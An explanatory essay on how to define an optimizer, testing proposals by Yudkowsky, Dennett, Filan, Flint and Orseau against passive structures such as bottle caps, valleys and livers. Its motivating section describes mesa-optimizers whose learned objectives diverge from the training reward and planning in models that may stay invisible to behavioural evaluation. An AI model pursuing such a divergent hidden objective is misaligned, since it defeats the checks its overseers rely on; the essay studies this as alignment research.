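# Bottle caps, balls in basins and other passive structures as counterexamples to definitions of an optimizer

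## The cases and what they are meant to test

An optimizer, loosely speaking, is something that pushes part of the world towards states that rank high by some standard. A route-planning program is one because it searches possible routes for a short one. People who study the risks of advanced AI use the word often, because much of what they fear comes from systems that steer events very effectively towards the wrong end. Dovetail, a research group working on the theory of agents, reports in *Defining optimization* that the term has no accepted formal definition and that people mostly feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

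A good part of the disagreement concerns dull objects. A passive structure is an object that affects outcomes through its shape, position or material, without sensing, computing or drawing on its own energy supply. Some passive structures hold the world in a narrow range of states about as reliably as a machine built for the job, and under several proposed definitions they therefore qualify as optimizers. These are the usual suspects, with two additions:

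- A cap on a bottle of water. Without it the water evaporates, or spills when someone knocks the bottle over. The AI researcher Daniel Filan published the example in 2018 and credits it to a conversation with Abram Demski.
- A ball in a valley. Wherever on the slopes it starts, it rolls to the bottom, and after a shove it rolls back.
- A rock on a beach. Its molecules stay bound together in one lump, and that is all that happens.
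- A rock that happens to have the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a valve would, by accident. The case comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*.
- A valley that holds a lake. It confines water much as the cap does, and nobody made it.
- A dam. It confines water in the same way as the valley, and engineers planned it.

The valley and the dam have nearly the same present effect on the water, so a definition that counts only one of them as an optimizer has to consider what produced each one.

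### Why anyone wants a definition

Filan was worried about machine learning. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the training procedure searches for a controller, here a neural network that takes in an observation and puts out an action, that earns a high score. This search is optimization, and the programmers know about it because they set it up. They may not know whether the resulting controller also optimizes, by comparing possible actions on some metric of its own and taking the best. During training, that metric would have stayed close to the reward, because otherwise training would have selected a different controller. After training, the metric and the reward can diverge.

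*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy case in which an agent learns to find doors in mazes. The doors in every training maze happen to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned system that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. They worry partly that one could arise without any programmer intending it, and then take extreme actions well outside its intended job.

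Nobody had a clear example at the time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a network trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can ruin a level. The training was "model-free", meaning that the network was given neither a planning routine nor a model of the game's rules. It nevertheless learned to store its future moves in particular parts of its internal state. It extends candidate paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, cuts back paths that run into obstacles, and selects the strongest path that remains. Its internal scoring differs a little from the reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the values the network assigns to paths ignore length, and short paths tend to win only because they connect first.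 This difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is the kind Filan had in mind.

Filan wanted a definition that one could check against an algorithm's source code before running it, since running a system to find out whether it is a dangerous optimizer defeats the purpose of checking. *Defining optimization* distinguishes a definition, which fixes what makes a system an optimizer, from an effective method, which finds out whether a given system is one, perhaps with approximations. A good definition may not come with such a method. Bottle caps test the definition. We already know how a bottle cap works, so if a definition gives the wrong answer about one, the error can't be due to missing information.

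### How a bottle cap counts against a definition

A counterexample to a definition of an optimizer is an object that the definition misclassifies. The definition may include something that people are confident is not an optimizer, or exclude something that they are confident is one.

Wrong inclusion is counting a non-optimizer as an optimizer. Filan used the cap to charge this against definitions under which a system optimizes a goal if the goal fares much better than it would without the system. Wrong exclusion is leaving out a real optimizer, and Filan later found a case of that as well, against the same family of definitions, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A good Go player is thinking through the moves and playing to win. Unknown to the player, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if the player blunders or drops dead. Take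 the player away and that side becomes more likely to win. So by the rule, the player is not optimizing for a win, though it is hard to know what else to call it. (The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility, in which a backup mechanism stands by and never has to act.)

The two cases together are a stronger objection than either alone because they show that the definition is both too loose and too tight. A definition with only one of these faults can be tightened or loosened, but one with both needs a different condition. Tightening can also exclude too much, as requiring an optimizer to have moving parts would rule out every computer program as well as the bottle cap.

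One response to an awkward case is to abandon the definition. Filan did this and concluded that a better definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm that a system runs.

Another response is to keep the definition and add a clause that excludes the counterexample. The philosopher Daniel Dennett did this for the related concept of a believer, which *True Believers* (1981) defines as any system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A lectern seems to qualify, because it stays put, just as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted above all to remain there. Dennett replies that treating the lectern this way adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew it would do nothing and picked its beliefs and desires to fit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring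 Optimization Power* has a similar clause for a coin that always lands heads. There is no need to suppose that the coin wants heads when "it always lands heads" covers the facts. Such clauses are justified when they follow from the purpose of the definition, as Dennett's does, because he treats systems as rational agents in order to predict them. A clause added only to exclude lecterns would leave the definition open to other counterexamples.

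The remaining option is to accept the surprising result that these structures are optimizers. Dovetail does so for balls in valleys and similar systems, calling them boring optimizers and agents the narrower, interesting class. The unfinished *draft introduction to optimization* also separates optimizers from agents, on the grounds that the broad concept needs sorting out before the complicated special case. Dovetail's *Optimization* distinguishes the two by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about their changes and a ball is not. *Defining optimization*, however, would not typically call the bottle cap an optimizer.

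Counting the ball as an optimizer does little harm to a general theory of how systems end up in unlikely states, and may even be an advantage. It does much more harm to Filan's purpose, because an engineer learns very little from a warning that applies equally to a neural network and to a ball in a valley. If the warning is now about "agents" instead, then "agent" is the word that needs a definition.

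### A marble in a bowl

Most of the vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule. A kitchen bowl is enough to illustrate these terms.

If the bowl sits on a table one metre square, and the table top is divided into one-centimetre squares, a marble's state can be described by only the square it is over. This description allows 10,000 states, which together make up the configuration space. If the bowl is 30 centimetres across, it covers about 700 squares. A marble released at rest over any of these rolls down and settles near the lowest point, say within the 4 squares around the centre. Those 4 squares are the target set, the small set of states towards which the system moves. The 700 squares are the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target set. A marble placed on any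 of the other 9,300 squares stays there.

A perturbation is a change imposed on the system from outside while it runs. If the marble is flicked gently, it climbs the side of the basin and comes back, but if it is flicked over the rim, it does not return. One can also perturb the basin, for instance by turning it upside down, so that a marble no longer settles at the centre. Whether a system withstands perturbation therefore depends on which perturbations one considers.

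The basin also depends on which variables the configuration space includes. Position alone doesn't determine whether a marble returns, because a fast marble near the centre can fly out of the bowl where a slow one would settle. Once the configuration space includes speed, the basin is a set of combinations of position and speed, and being over the bowl no longer guarantees a return.

The system boundary is the choice of what counts as part of the system and what counts as surroundings. If the boundary includes only the marble, the system has no tendency to go anywhere in particular. The tendency appears when the boundary also includes the bowl. If it includes a child who fetches the marble whenever it escapes and drops it back in, the basin grows from 700 squares to all 10,000, though the bowl has not changed. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly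 every agent admits many plausible boundaries. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on the activity.

### Behaviour and structure

One can describe the bowl example from outside by saying where the marble goes, without knowing why it goes there. Some definitions of an optimizer also depend only on what a system does, or would do under other conditions, while others depend on what goes on inside it. Hubinger and colleagues give a definition of the second kind, in which being an optimizer depends on which algorithm a system physically implements and is "not a property of its input-output behavior".

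An object's behaviour fits too many goals. Any object, for example, perfectly meets the objective "behave exactly as this object behaves". Hubinger and colleagues point out that bricks and bottle caps have objectives in this trivial sense, and that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful. Abel and colleagues add a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be ascribed the goal of doing so, and a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. They also recall a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A behavioural definition therefore needs a rule about which goals count, and the rule has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

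Structural evidence has a different drawback, which is that someone has to look inside the system and recognize what is there. Earlier researchers had inferred that the Sokoban network plans partly from its performance, since it solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first observation ten times over. This suggests that the network used the extra computation to plan, but other explanations are possible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) read plans out of the network's activations and then altered them, which changed what the agent did. Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored memory of the 59 channels that they had identified as holding the plan, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, they also wiped a random 37 of the plan channels, and the solve rate still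 fell by 41.3%. It is hard to see how watching the network play could have located the plan so exactly.

Large language models are harder cases. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) considers whether a model might form representations of its future output that shape the text while remaining "entirely invisible to behavioral evaluation". It distinguishes information that is present in the network, which a simple trained classifier can detect, from information that the network uses, which researchers can detect only by swapping internal activations and checking whether the output changes. The presence of information turned out to be a poor guide to its use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that larger models plan more, but with different circuits for different tasks. This makes it harder to identify optimization from source code. If there is no single planning routine, a check that recognizes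 one mechanism may miss another, and a structural definition will have to pick out something that the mechanisms share.

The main proposals, some behavioural and some structural, come to six:

- An optimizer makes some outcome much better than it would be if the object were absent or something random stood in its place (Yudkowsky's measure is the best-known relative).
- An optimizer is a thing whose behaviour one predicts best by treating it as pursuing a goal, as in Dennett's account of believers.
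- Optimization belongs to a whole system that moves from many starting states to a few target states despite disturbance; this is Alex Flint's proposal of 2020.
- An optimizer detects how far things are from a goal and adjusts what it does accordingly, an idea from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines.
- An optimizer runs an internal search, comparing candidate outputs or plans by an objective represented inside it, as Hubinger and colleagues require.
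- An agent, the term that Kenton and colleagues prefer, is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way.

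## Comparing the outcome with what would happen without the object

The simplest of the six proposals compares how well a goal is met with the object present to how well it would be met with nothing, or something random, in its place. Applying this rule doesn't require examining the object's internals or deciding whether it wants anything.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky put the comparison into numbers in October 2008. The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* has four steps.

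1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best. Only the order matters, so nobody has to settle how much better one outcome is than another.
2. Choose a baseline, which here means a probability for each outcome on the assumption that no optimizer is at work. If the number of outcomes is finite, the simplest choice is to treat them all as equally likely.
3. Take the outcome that actually occurred, and add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high. Call the total p.
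4. Calculate log2(1/p). This is the number of bits of optimization.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott, 2023) gives an example in which the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes occurs. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, and the worst would have scored 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

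The measure is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of minds. The same four steps apply to a chess program, a species adapting to a drier climate and a person looking for a cheap flight, and the answers are in the same unit. Scores for independent achievements add up because their probabilities multiply, so two unrelated outcomes of 10 bits each make 20 bits together. MacDermott modelled the measure on Claude Shannon's information theory, which provided a scale for the vague word "information" that works for any kind of message.

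A high score is also evidence that an optimizer was present, because the outcome would be very surprising under the baseline, which assumes there was none. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that this inference repeats a familiar mistake about p-values by ignoring how well an optimizer would have done. If every optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against optimization, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

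Another reader complained that climbing a single hill gets the same score as finding the highest peak among many, if the two targets are equally small. Yudkowsky accepted this. The measure depends on the size of the target, not on how hard it would be for a particular kind of search to find. A passive structure can therefore score highly by reaching a very small target without any search.

### A cap and a lake in numbers

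The probabilities here are invented. Suppose an uncapped bottle keeps its water in on 1 trip in 1,000, and a random lid from a kitchen drawer would keep it in on 9 trips in 10. For the valley, suppose the outcome is a lake still standing at the end of a dry summer. Flat ground in the same place would have such a lake in 1 summer in 4,000, and a random valley from the same mountains would have one in 1 summer in 2.

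| Object | Best outcome | Baseline | p | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Water stays in | No cap | 1/1,000 | 10.0 |
| Cap | Water stays in | Random other lid | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| Cap | Water gets out | No cap | 1 | 0 |
| Valley | Lake remains | Flat ground | 1/4,000 | 12.0 |
| Valley | Lake remains | Random other valley | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| Valley | Ground dries out | Flat ground | 1 | 0 |

The zeros come from reversing the order of preference. For someone who wants the bottle empty, water staying in is the worst outcome, so every outcome is at least as good and p is 1.

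The cap is the same in both cases, so the difference between 10 bits and 0.15 bits comes entirely from the baseline. Both comparisons make sense, since one measures the effect of having a lid on the bottle and the other the effect of having this lid instead of another.

The valley scores higher than the bottle cap, although nobody made the valley. A dam that held back the same lake would get the same score as the valley, because the calculation uses only the outcome, the ranking and the baseline.

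If we treat all states as equally likely, the marble in the bowl also scores well. It comes to rest over one of 4 squares out of 10,000, which gives 11.3 bits. But with this baseline, the score depends on how finely we describe the world. In another essay, Yudkowsky observes that hardly any arrangement of the roughly 10^29 atoms in a Toyota Corolla would be a car. Hardly any would be a rock either, so a rock on a beach gets an enormous score for remaining a rock. A reader of MacDermott's post took this further by jokingly proposing a ranking that puts "the laws of physics continue unbroken" above a zillion outcomes in which something breaks them. Whatever happens then gets a very high score.

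### What would have happened anyway

MacDermott therefore replaces the equal count with a default distribution, meaning one's beliefs about what will happen if one doesn't act. The example in the discussion under the post is a room-tidying robot. Its owner believes that without the robot, the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it.

Some readers disliked that the score depends on somebody's beliefs. One argued that a person who knew everything about the world would know the robot was going to tidy the room, so nothing would surprise them and nothing would ever be an optimizer. MacDermott replied that the 11 bits come from uncertainty about a room without the robot, so knowing about the robot doesn't change them. Greater confidence that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot raises the score. Anyone who dislikes imagined worlds can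 run a controlled experiment by putting a robot in one of two identical messy rooms.

It would be hard to object to such an experiment for a bottle cap, since it needs only a thousand trips with an open bottle. But the experimenter still has to decide what to do with the control bottle, and the result could be 10 bits or 0.15 bits depending on that decision.

Another reader thought that finding the right default distribution was nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good measure should reflect that. But to say how likely a taco is by default in each place, we must already know how hard it is to get one there, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

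Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, finds a related difficulty in an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To score the friend, we imagine a baseline driver who turns at random at each junction. You don't expect your friend to drive this way, because you believe they are capably heading for the airport whichever way the car turns. To build the baseline, we have to forget that the friend is pursuing a goal while keeping everything else we know. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would already need a way of detecting agents. If so, the comparison can only test something we already suspect is an optimizer.

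But the ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Second place out of three scores the same whether it is nearly as good as first or barely better than last. MacDermott tried using utilities, which are numerical values for outcomes, measured up from the worst outcome. This fails because adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening pushes every score towards zero. Nearly all the value then lies in avoiding the catastrophe, which would have been avoided anyway. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later defined a measure for causal models instead, which explicitly describe what affects what, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

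### Treating the object as somebody's choice

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, reaches a similar comparison from ethics. Preference utilitarianism holds that we should satisfy preferences, so a formal version has to determine which physical things have preferences and what those preferences are. Oesterheld works with cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change by fixed rules, where nothing is labeled as an agent.

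Oesterheld's answer treats a goal as a hypothesis about why a given structure exists, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | structure) = P(structure | goal) × P(goal) / P(structure)

P(structure | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure. If many other structures would serve the goal equally well, each is less likely to be picked, so the structure is weaker evidence for the goal. For instance, a structure that increases entropy is weak evidence that anyone wanted more entropy, because entropy would increase without it. P(goal) is lower for complicated goals, which penalizes goals made up after the fact to fit the structure.

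Suppose that 1,000 different objects could sit on the mouth of the bottle and that 900 of them would keep the water in equally well. A chooser who wants to keep the water in picks our cap with probability 1/900, and one who doesn't care picks it with probability 1/1,000. The ratio is 1.11, or 0.15 bits of evidence for the goal. If our cap were the only object that worked, the ratio would be 1,000, or 10 bits. These are the two scores from the table. If we gave the goal a 1% chance beforehand and indifference 99%, the goal's probability would barely change if 900 objects worked, but would rise to about 91% if only our cap did.

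In this calculation, Oesterheld openly assumes that "this is the structure's goal" and "this was the goal of whoever chose the structure" are the same hypothesis, because a purely physical world contains nothing but the structure, and the second reading is easier to calculate with. For a bottle cap, the second reading is literally true, since somebody chose its structure. Filan's objection depends on treating the two as different hypotheses.

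### Filan's lid and Filan's liver

In his post on bottle caps, Filan criticizes definitions that compare the outcome with what would happen without the object, including Yudkowsky's and Oesterheld's. Under these definitions, the lid is optimizing for the water to stay in the bottle, since the water could spill without it. Filan disagrees, arguing that the lid is only a rigid object and that the optimizer was whoever designed it to keep the water in.

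Filan didn't consider this decisive. Yudkowsky also requires that no simpler description makes talk of optimization unnecessary, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description. Filan was uneasy about that requirement, because a system that pursues its goal badly and in complicated ways should surely still count as an optimizer, even if its source code makes it easy to predict. But a case with no simple description was still worth finding.

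That case was Filan's own liver, a complicated organ that is hard to describe. Without it, or with something very different in its place, Filan would die, earn nothing and have a much lower bank balance. If the rest of the body works as it does, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would make Filan much richer. So the liver beats the baseline and comes close to the best possible result. If 1 random replacement in a million (another invented number) would have kept Filan alive and in work, the liver would score 20 bits for the bank balance, twice as much as the cap scores for the water.

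Nobody thinks that livers are trying to make money. Filan would rather say that the liver detoxifies various substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, even though this description is less precise. Livers are connected with money partly because evolution produced them, and evolution somewhat resembles an optimization process for animals that reproduce a lot. Reproducing a lot has a good deal to do with staying alive and having resources. The liver also helps with digestion, and people have to digest food to earn money. Flint later answered by considering the larger system to which the liver belongs.

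I think the liver is the stronger case because it also shows that the comparison can pick the wrong goal. For the lid, the comparison at least identifies the right goal and only assigns it to the wrong thing, but for the liver it identifies a goal that nobody ever had for it, including the organ itself and evolution.

### The amendments

One reader of Filan's post noticed that the lid and the liver both come from powerful optimizers with relevant aims, and proposed using the same condition to define "downstream from an optimizer" instead. Under this proposal, a system is downstream from an optimizer of an objective if that objective is achieved much better with the system than without it. The lid is downstream from its designer and the liver from evolution, and neither has to be an optimizer itself.

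Filan agreed that this comparison mattered but found that the amended rule still included too much. There would be no Holiday Inns without natural selection or the Earth's crust, so the rule implies that both are downstream from something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. It also still implies that the liver is downstream from an optimizer of Filan's income. The valley is a simpler counterexample, because the lake depends heavily on it and nobody in the valley's causal history wanted a lake.

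The reader then added that the system must be causally downstream from the optimizer. This rules out the crust, which existed before any hotelier. But to apply the condition, we now have to identify the optimizer first and then trace its effects, so we can no longer use the condition to define what an optimizer is.

Another suggestion was to consider mediation. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so it is better to call it a health optimizer. But the liver affects health only through particular chemical reactions, and those affect it only through still smaller events. If this rule is applied repeatedly on its own, every object optimizes for exactly its own physical effects, which is a trivial objective. The same commenter wanted a complexity penalty to counter this, so that the chosen goal is both close to what the object does and short to state.

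The commenter suggested measuring a description's complexity against the concepts that the describer already has. To a layperson, "keeps the body healthy" is a good short description of a liver, and the details about toxins and proteins add a lot of new information. To a medical scientist, those details add little, so the longer description is clearly better. That seems a sensible account of how people describe organs, but as a definition it has the awkward result that a liver's goal depends on how much the describer knows about medicine. Oesterheld's P(goal) also penalizes complexity, by favoring goals that take few symbols to write in some programming language, so it similarly depends on the choice of language.

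Neither amendment changes much for the lid, because "keep the water in" is a short goal and the lid achieves it as directly as anything could.

### Subtracting the average

Alex Altair, who writes Dovetail's wiki, tried a different fix in an unfinished March 2023 piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*. Some systems drift up or down a ranking by default, so he looks at how far a system departs from that drift.

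A system's "relative optimization" is the score of its final state minus the score of its initial state, where each score is log2(1/p). Altair defines "counterfactual optimization" as the difference between a system's relative optimization and the average relative optimization over a set of starting conditions, and remarks that such measures let us talk more precisely about "things like bottlecaps as optimizers".

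With the invented numbers from before, a full bottle scores 10 bits and an empty one scores 0. A capped bottle starts and ends full, so its relative optimization is 0. An open bottle starts full and nearly always ends empty, so its relative optimization is about −10 bits on average. Subtracting that average from the capped bottle's 0 gives the cap about 10 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. The separate steps show what the single number did not, that the capped bottle never moves up the ranking and the cap's score comes from open bottles moving down. This fits *Defining optimization*, also on Altair's wiki, which describes the cap as a tiny change that greatly shrinks the range of possible futures. On that account, a capped bottle sitting still isn't an optimizing system.

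The marble behaves differently. If we rank the 4 central squares at the top and treat all the others as equal, a marble that rolls to the centre from elsewhere in the bowl gains 11.3 bits. The average gain over all 10,000 starting squares is only 0.8 bits, because most marbles sit still on the table, so our marble is 10.5 bits above average. If we average over only the 700 squares of the basin, almost every marble gains as much as ours, which is then less than 0.1 bits above average. Altair doesn't specify which starting conditions to use, but suggests all possible ones or a statistical sample. We therefore still have to choose a baseline, now by choosing which starting conditions to average over.

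A reader of the draft was surprised to find bottle caps under this heading. In this reader's view, a cap isn't an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in if its surroundings change, so the test should measure robustness. A commenter on Filan's post had imagined a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on the bottle. An ordinary cap does equally well in ordinary conditions, but only the superintelligent one stays on when somebody is determined to remove it.

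The draft's section on robustness uses an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A "glider gun" is a pattern that keeps sending out small moving patterns called gliders. One could flip a single cell, run the grid for 1,000 steps, count the gliders and repeat this for every cell. Altair expected most flips either to do no harm or to destroy the gun, but hadn't run the calculation. In a similar test, a bottle cap would withstand shaking and tipping, but not being cut with a knife or opened by a toddler. Robustness comes in degrees, so the reader's objection needs a threshold at which something counts as an optimizer.

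Altair also uses such changes to locate an optimizer. If changing one region of a system destroys the result, the optimizer is "in" that region. *Optimizer*, another page of the wiki, repeats the idea but leaves open whether the test is sufficient. The bottle example suggests that it isn't. A hole in the cap lets the water out, but so does a hole in the side or the bottom. By this test, the optimizer is the whole container, not just the cap.

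### The player with a master standing by

Filan's Go player is the opposite case, a real optimizer that the comparison fails to identify as one. Filan modeled the case on one of Frankfurt's, in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for the killing although she couldn't have avoided it, so responsibility can't require that she could have done otherwise. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Shin Jinseo has the role of the chip.

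Suppose that the player wins 70% of games against this opponent and that Shin would win 99%. A win then has a baseline probability of 0.99 and scores about 0.01 bits. If we reverse the ranking, as we did for the cap, a loss has a baseline probability of 0.01 and scores 6.6 bits. The player loses 30% of the time, so the average is about 2 bits in favour of losing. Applied literally, the measure classifies a good player who is trying hard to win as an optimizer for losing.

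Passive structures can also have backups. Many bottles are sold with a foil seal under the cap. While the foil is on, removing the cap makes no difference to the water, so the cap scores 0. Without the foil, the same cap scores 10 bits.

We could fix this by leaving Shin out of the baseline. If the player's moves were random and nobody took over, that side would almost never win, so the real player would get a high score. But we would need a reason to remove Shin and keep the opponent, the board and the rules. This is Demski's difficulty again, because we have to know which parts of the scene are pursuing which goals before we can build the comparison.

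One reply to Filan accepts the low score, because if the player's goal really is for their side to win, not handing the game to Shin is a mistake. The player may still be optimizing very well for something else, such as winning unaided or having fun. To rule out trivial objectives, the replier would allow only simple goals.

That leaves the fact that the player doesn't know Shin is there. The replier's own example is another Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. Other people have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings. She loves paintings and presses it often, but the button destroys them. If we judged her by the real consequences, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings, which is absurd. To avoid this, we would have to judge her by what the button was likely to do, given her evidence.

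We must then choose whose probabilities to use. If we apply one standard set to everybody, anyone who starts from different beliefs will look foolish or perverse. If we use the agent's own, we have to work out what they are, which the replier considers the core of the problem. Using the agent's own probabilities would probably handle the Go player correctly, since he expects to lose by playing badly, but it doesn't help with a bottle cap, which has no expectations.

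Filan responded by looking to a different kind of definition, and thought the one in Flint's *The ground of optimization* would class the player as optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

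## Calling something an optimizer when that is the best way to predict it

Another kind of definition calls something an optimizer when treating it as one predicts its behavior better, or more briefly, than a mechanical description does. For example, if a friend is driving you to the airport, you can predict where the car will stop by assuming that your friend wants to get there. This definition compares two descriptions of the object, so nobody has to imagine the world with the object removed. Much of the argument is about what the mechanical description may contain.

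### Dennett's three stances

The view goes back to Dennett, who distinguishes three strategies for predicting things. In the physical stance, the predictor uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, the predictor assumes that the thing will work as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, that assumption fails and the predictor has to return to physics. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to do whatever serves those desires. In chess, this reduces a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

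The intentional stance works on people, clams, thermostats and, to a small extent, lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning looks for the best way to the ground but sometimes settles for second best, which explained how to protect a water pump. Dennett doesn't try to separate the real believers from the things we merely treat as believers. But he excludes the lectern, because attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts nothing that people didn't already expect.

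The bottle cap doesn't count as an optimizer under this definition, for the same reason. Knowing that it is a stiff disc screwed onto a bottle is enough to predict that it will stay there. "It wants to keep the water in" adds no correct predictions and suggests some wrong ones, such as that a loose cap will tighten itself. The ball in the valley is a little harder to rule out, since "it wants to be as low as possible" correctly predicts that the ball will come back after a shove. But it also predicts that the ball will climb a small ridge to reach a deeper valley nearby, which is wrong. Newton's laws predict both that the ball comes back and that it doesn't climb the ridge.

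Dennett's account of the intentional stance suggests that being an optimizer in this sense doesn't depend only on our ignorance. We are free to take the stance or not, but how well it works is "perfectly objective". The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict us particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat, and asked whether we would then have no beliefs. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict every movement of the fingers and vocal cords without seeing that countless other movements, even by a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

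A bottle cap is interchangeable too, since any lid that fits will do. Dennett compares the broker's order to a spark plug, which many different devices could replace in the same socket. Nobody thinks spark plugs have beliefs, so being replaceable isn't enough to show that something has them. The design stance already accounts for this pattern in caps and spark plugs, but no practical extension of physics or biology could predict what follows from the broker's order.

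### Yudkowsky's conditions

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses a rule from the minimum message length version of Occam's razor to decide when the intentional stance is justified: stating what a mind wants and how capable it is has to make the total description of events shorter. Suppose that 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence. If some mind wanted exactly this sequence, it hit a target of one in a billion, but describing that desire takes about 30 bits, as many as listing the flips. Some of the evidence is needed to establish that there is an optimizer, and more is needed to infer its preferences and power. Yudkowsky counts only the remaining evidence as "epistemic profit".

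Yudkowsky's third condition, that no better description is available, excludes the bottle cap. Describing the cap as "a rigid object of this shape" is more useful for prediction than calling it an optimizer, because we can predict from it both that the water will stay in when the bottle tips over and that a knife will go through the cap. The fourth condition is about the coin that always lands heads.

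The fourth condition also explains when calling a system an optimizer tends to be the best way to predict it. This happens when disturbing the system makes its intermediate steps hard to predict but leaves its final state easy to predict. A marble in a bumpy bowl fits this description quite well, because nobody can say which bumps it will hit after a flick, yet it ends up at the bottom. Excluding the marble requires the third condition, because "it rolls downhill and friction slows it" is also short and predicts the same final state.

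Yudkowsky acknowledges that these conditions concern the observer's knowledge. A powerful enough mind could model our brains like the parts of a machine and never need the intentional stance, though Dennett would say that such a mind had missed something.

### A rock and a robot

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. It describes a device by the outputs it gives for its inputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. In the most general version, a description L bits long has a prior probability of 2^−L. The observer multiplies this prior by the probability that the description gives to the observed behaviour, sums the results separately for devices and agents, and compares the totals.

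Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest description of a rock as a device takes 20 bits, the shortest description of it as an agent takes 35, and both predict the rock perfectly. The 15-bit difference makes the odds against "agent" 2^15, or 32,768, to 1. Watching the rock for longer doesn't change these odds, because both descriptions predict that it will do nothing.

Suppose a warehouse robot always returns to its charging dock by the shortest route across a floor of 128 squares, and there is only one shortest route each time. Suppose its agent description also takes 35 bits, with 7 for the dock's square and 28 for "takes the shortest route there". An observer who hasn't thought of the dock has to list the robot's moves, at 2 bits for each choice among four directions. After 10 moves the list is 20 bits long, and the robot looks as much like a device as the rock does. After 18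 moves the list is 36 bits long, so the agent description is shorter. After 100 moves the list is 200 bits long, while the agent description is still 35 bits.

A mechanical observer could do better with a table that gives a direction for each of the other 127 squares, which takes 254 bits and never grows. But the table is useless once the staff move the shelves. The agent description still works for anyone who can see where the shelves are.

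Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples in these terms. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, so physics predicts its motion better. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well even though it only reacts to the board and doesn't look ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance.

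### Experiments with a triangle

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves along a path they chose through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 10^14 possible sets of rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives their results, converted into bits. A lower number means the path is more probable under that kind of description.

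| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device (92%) |

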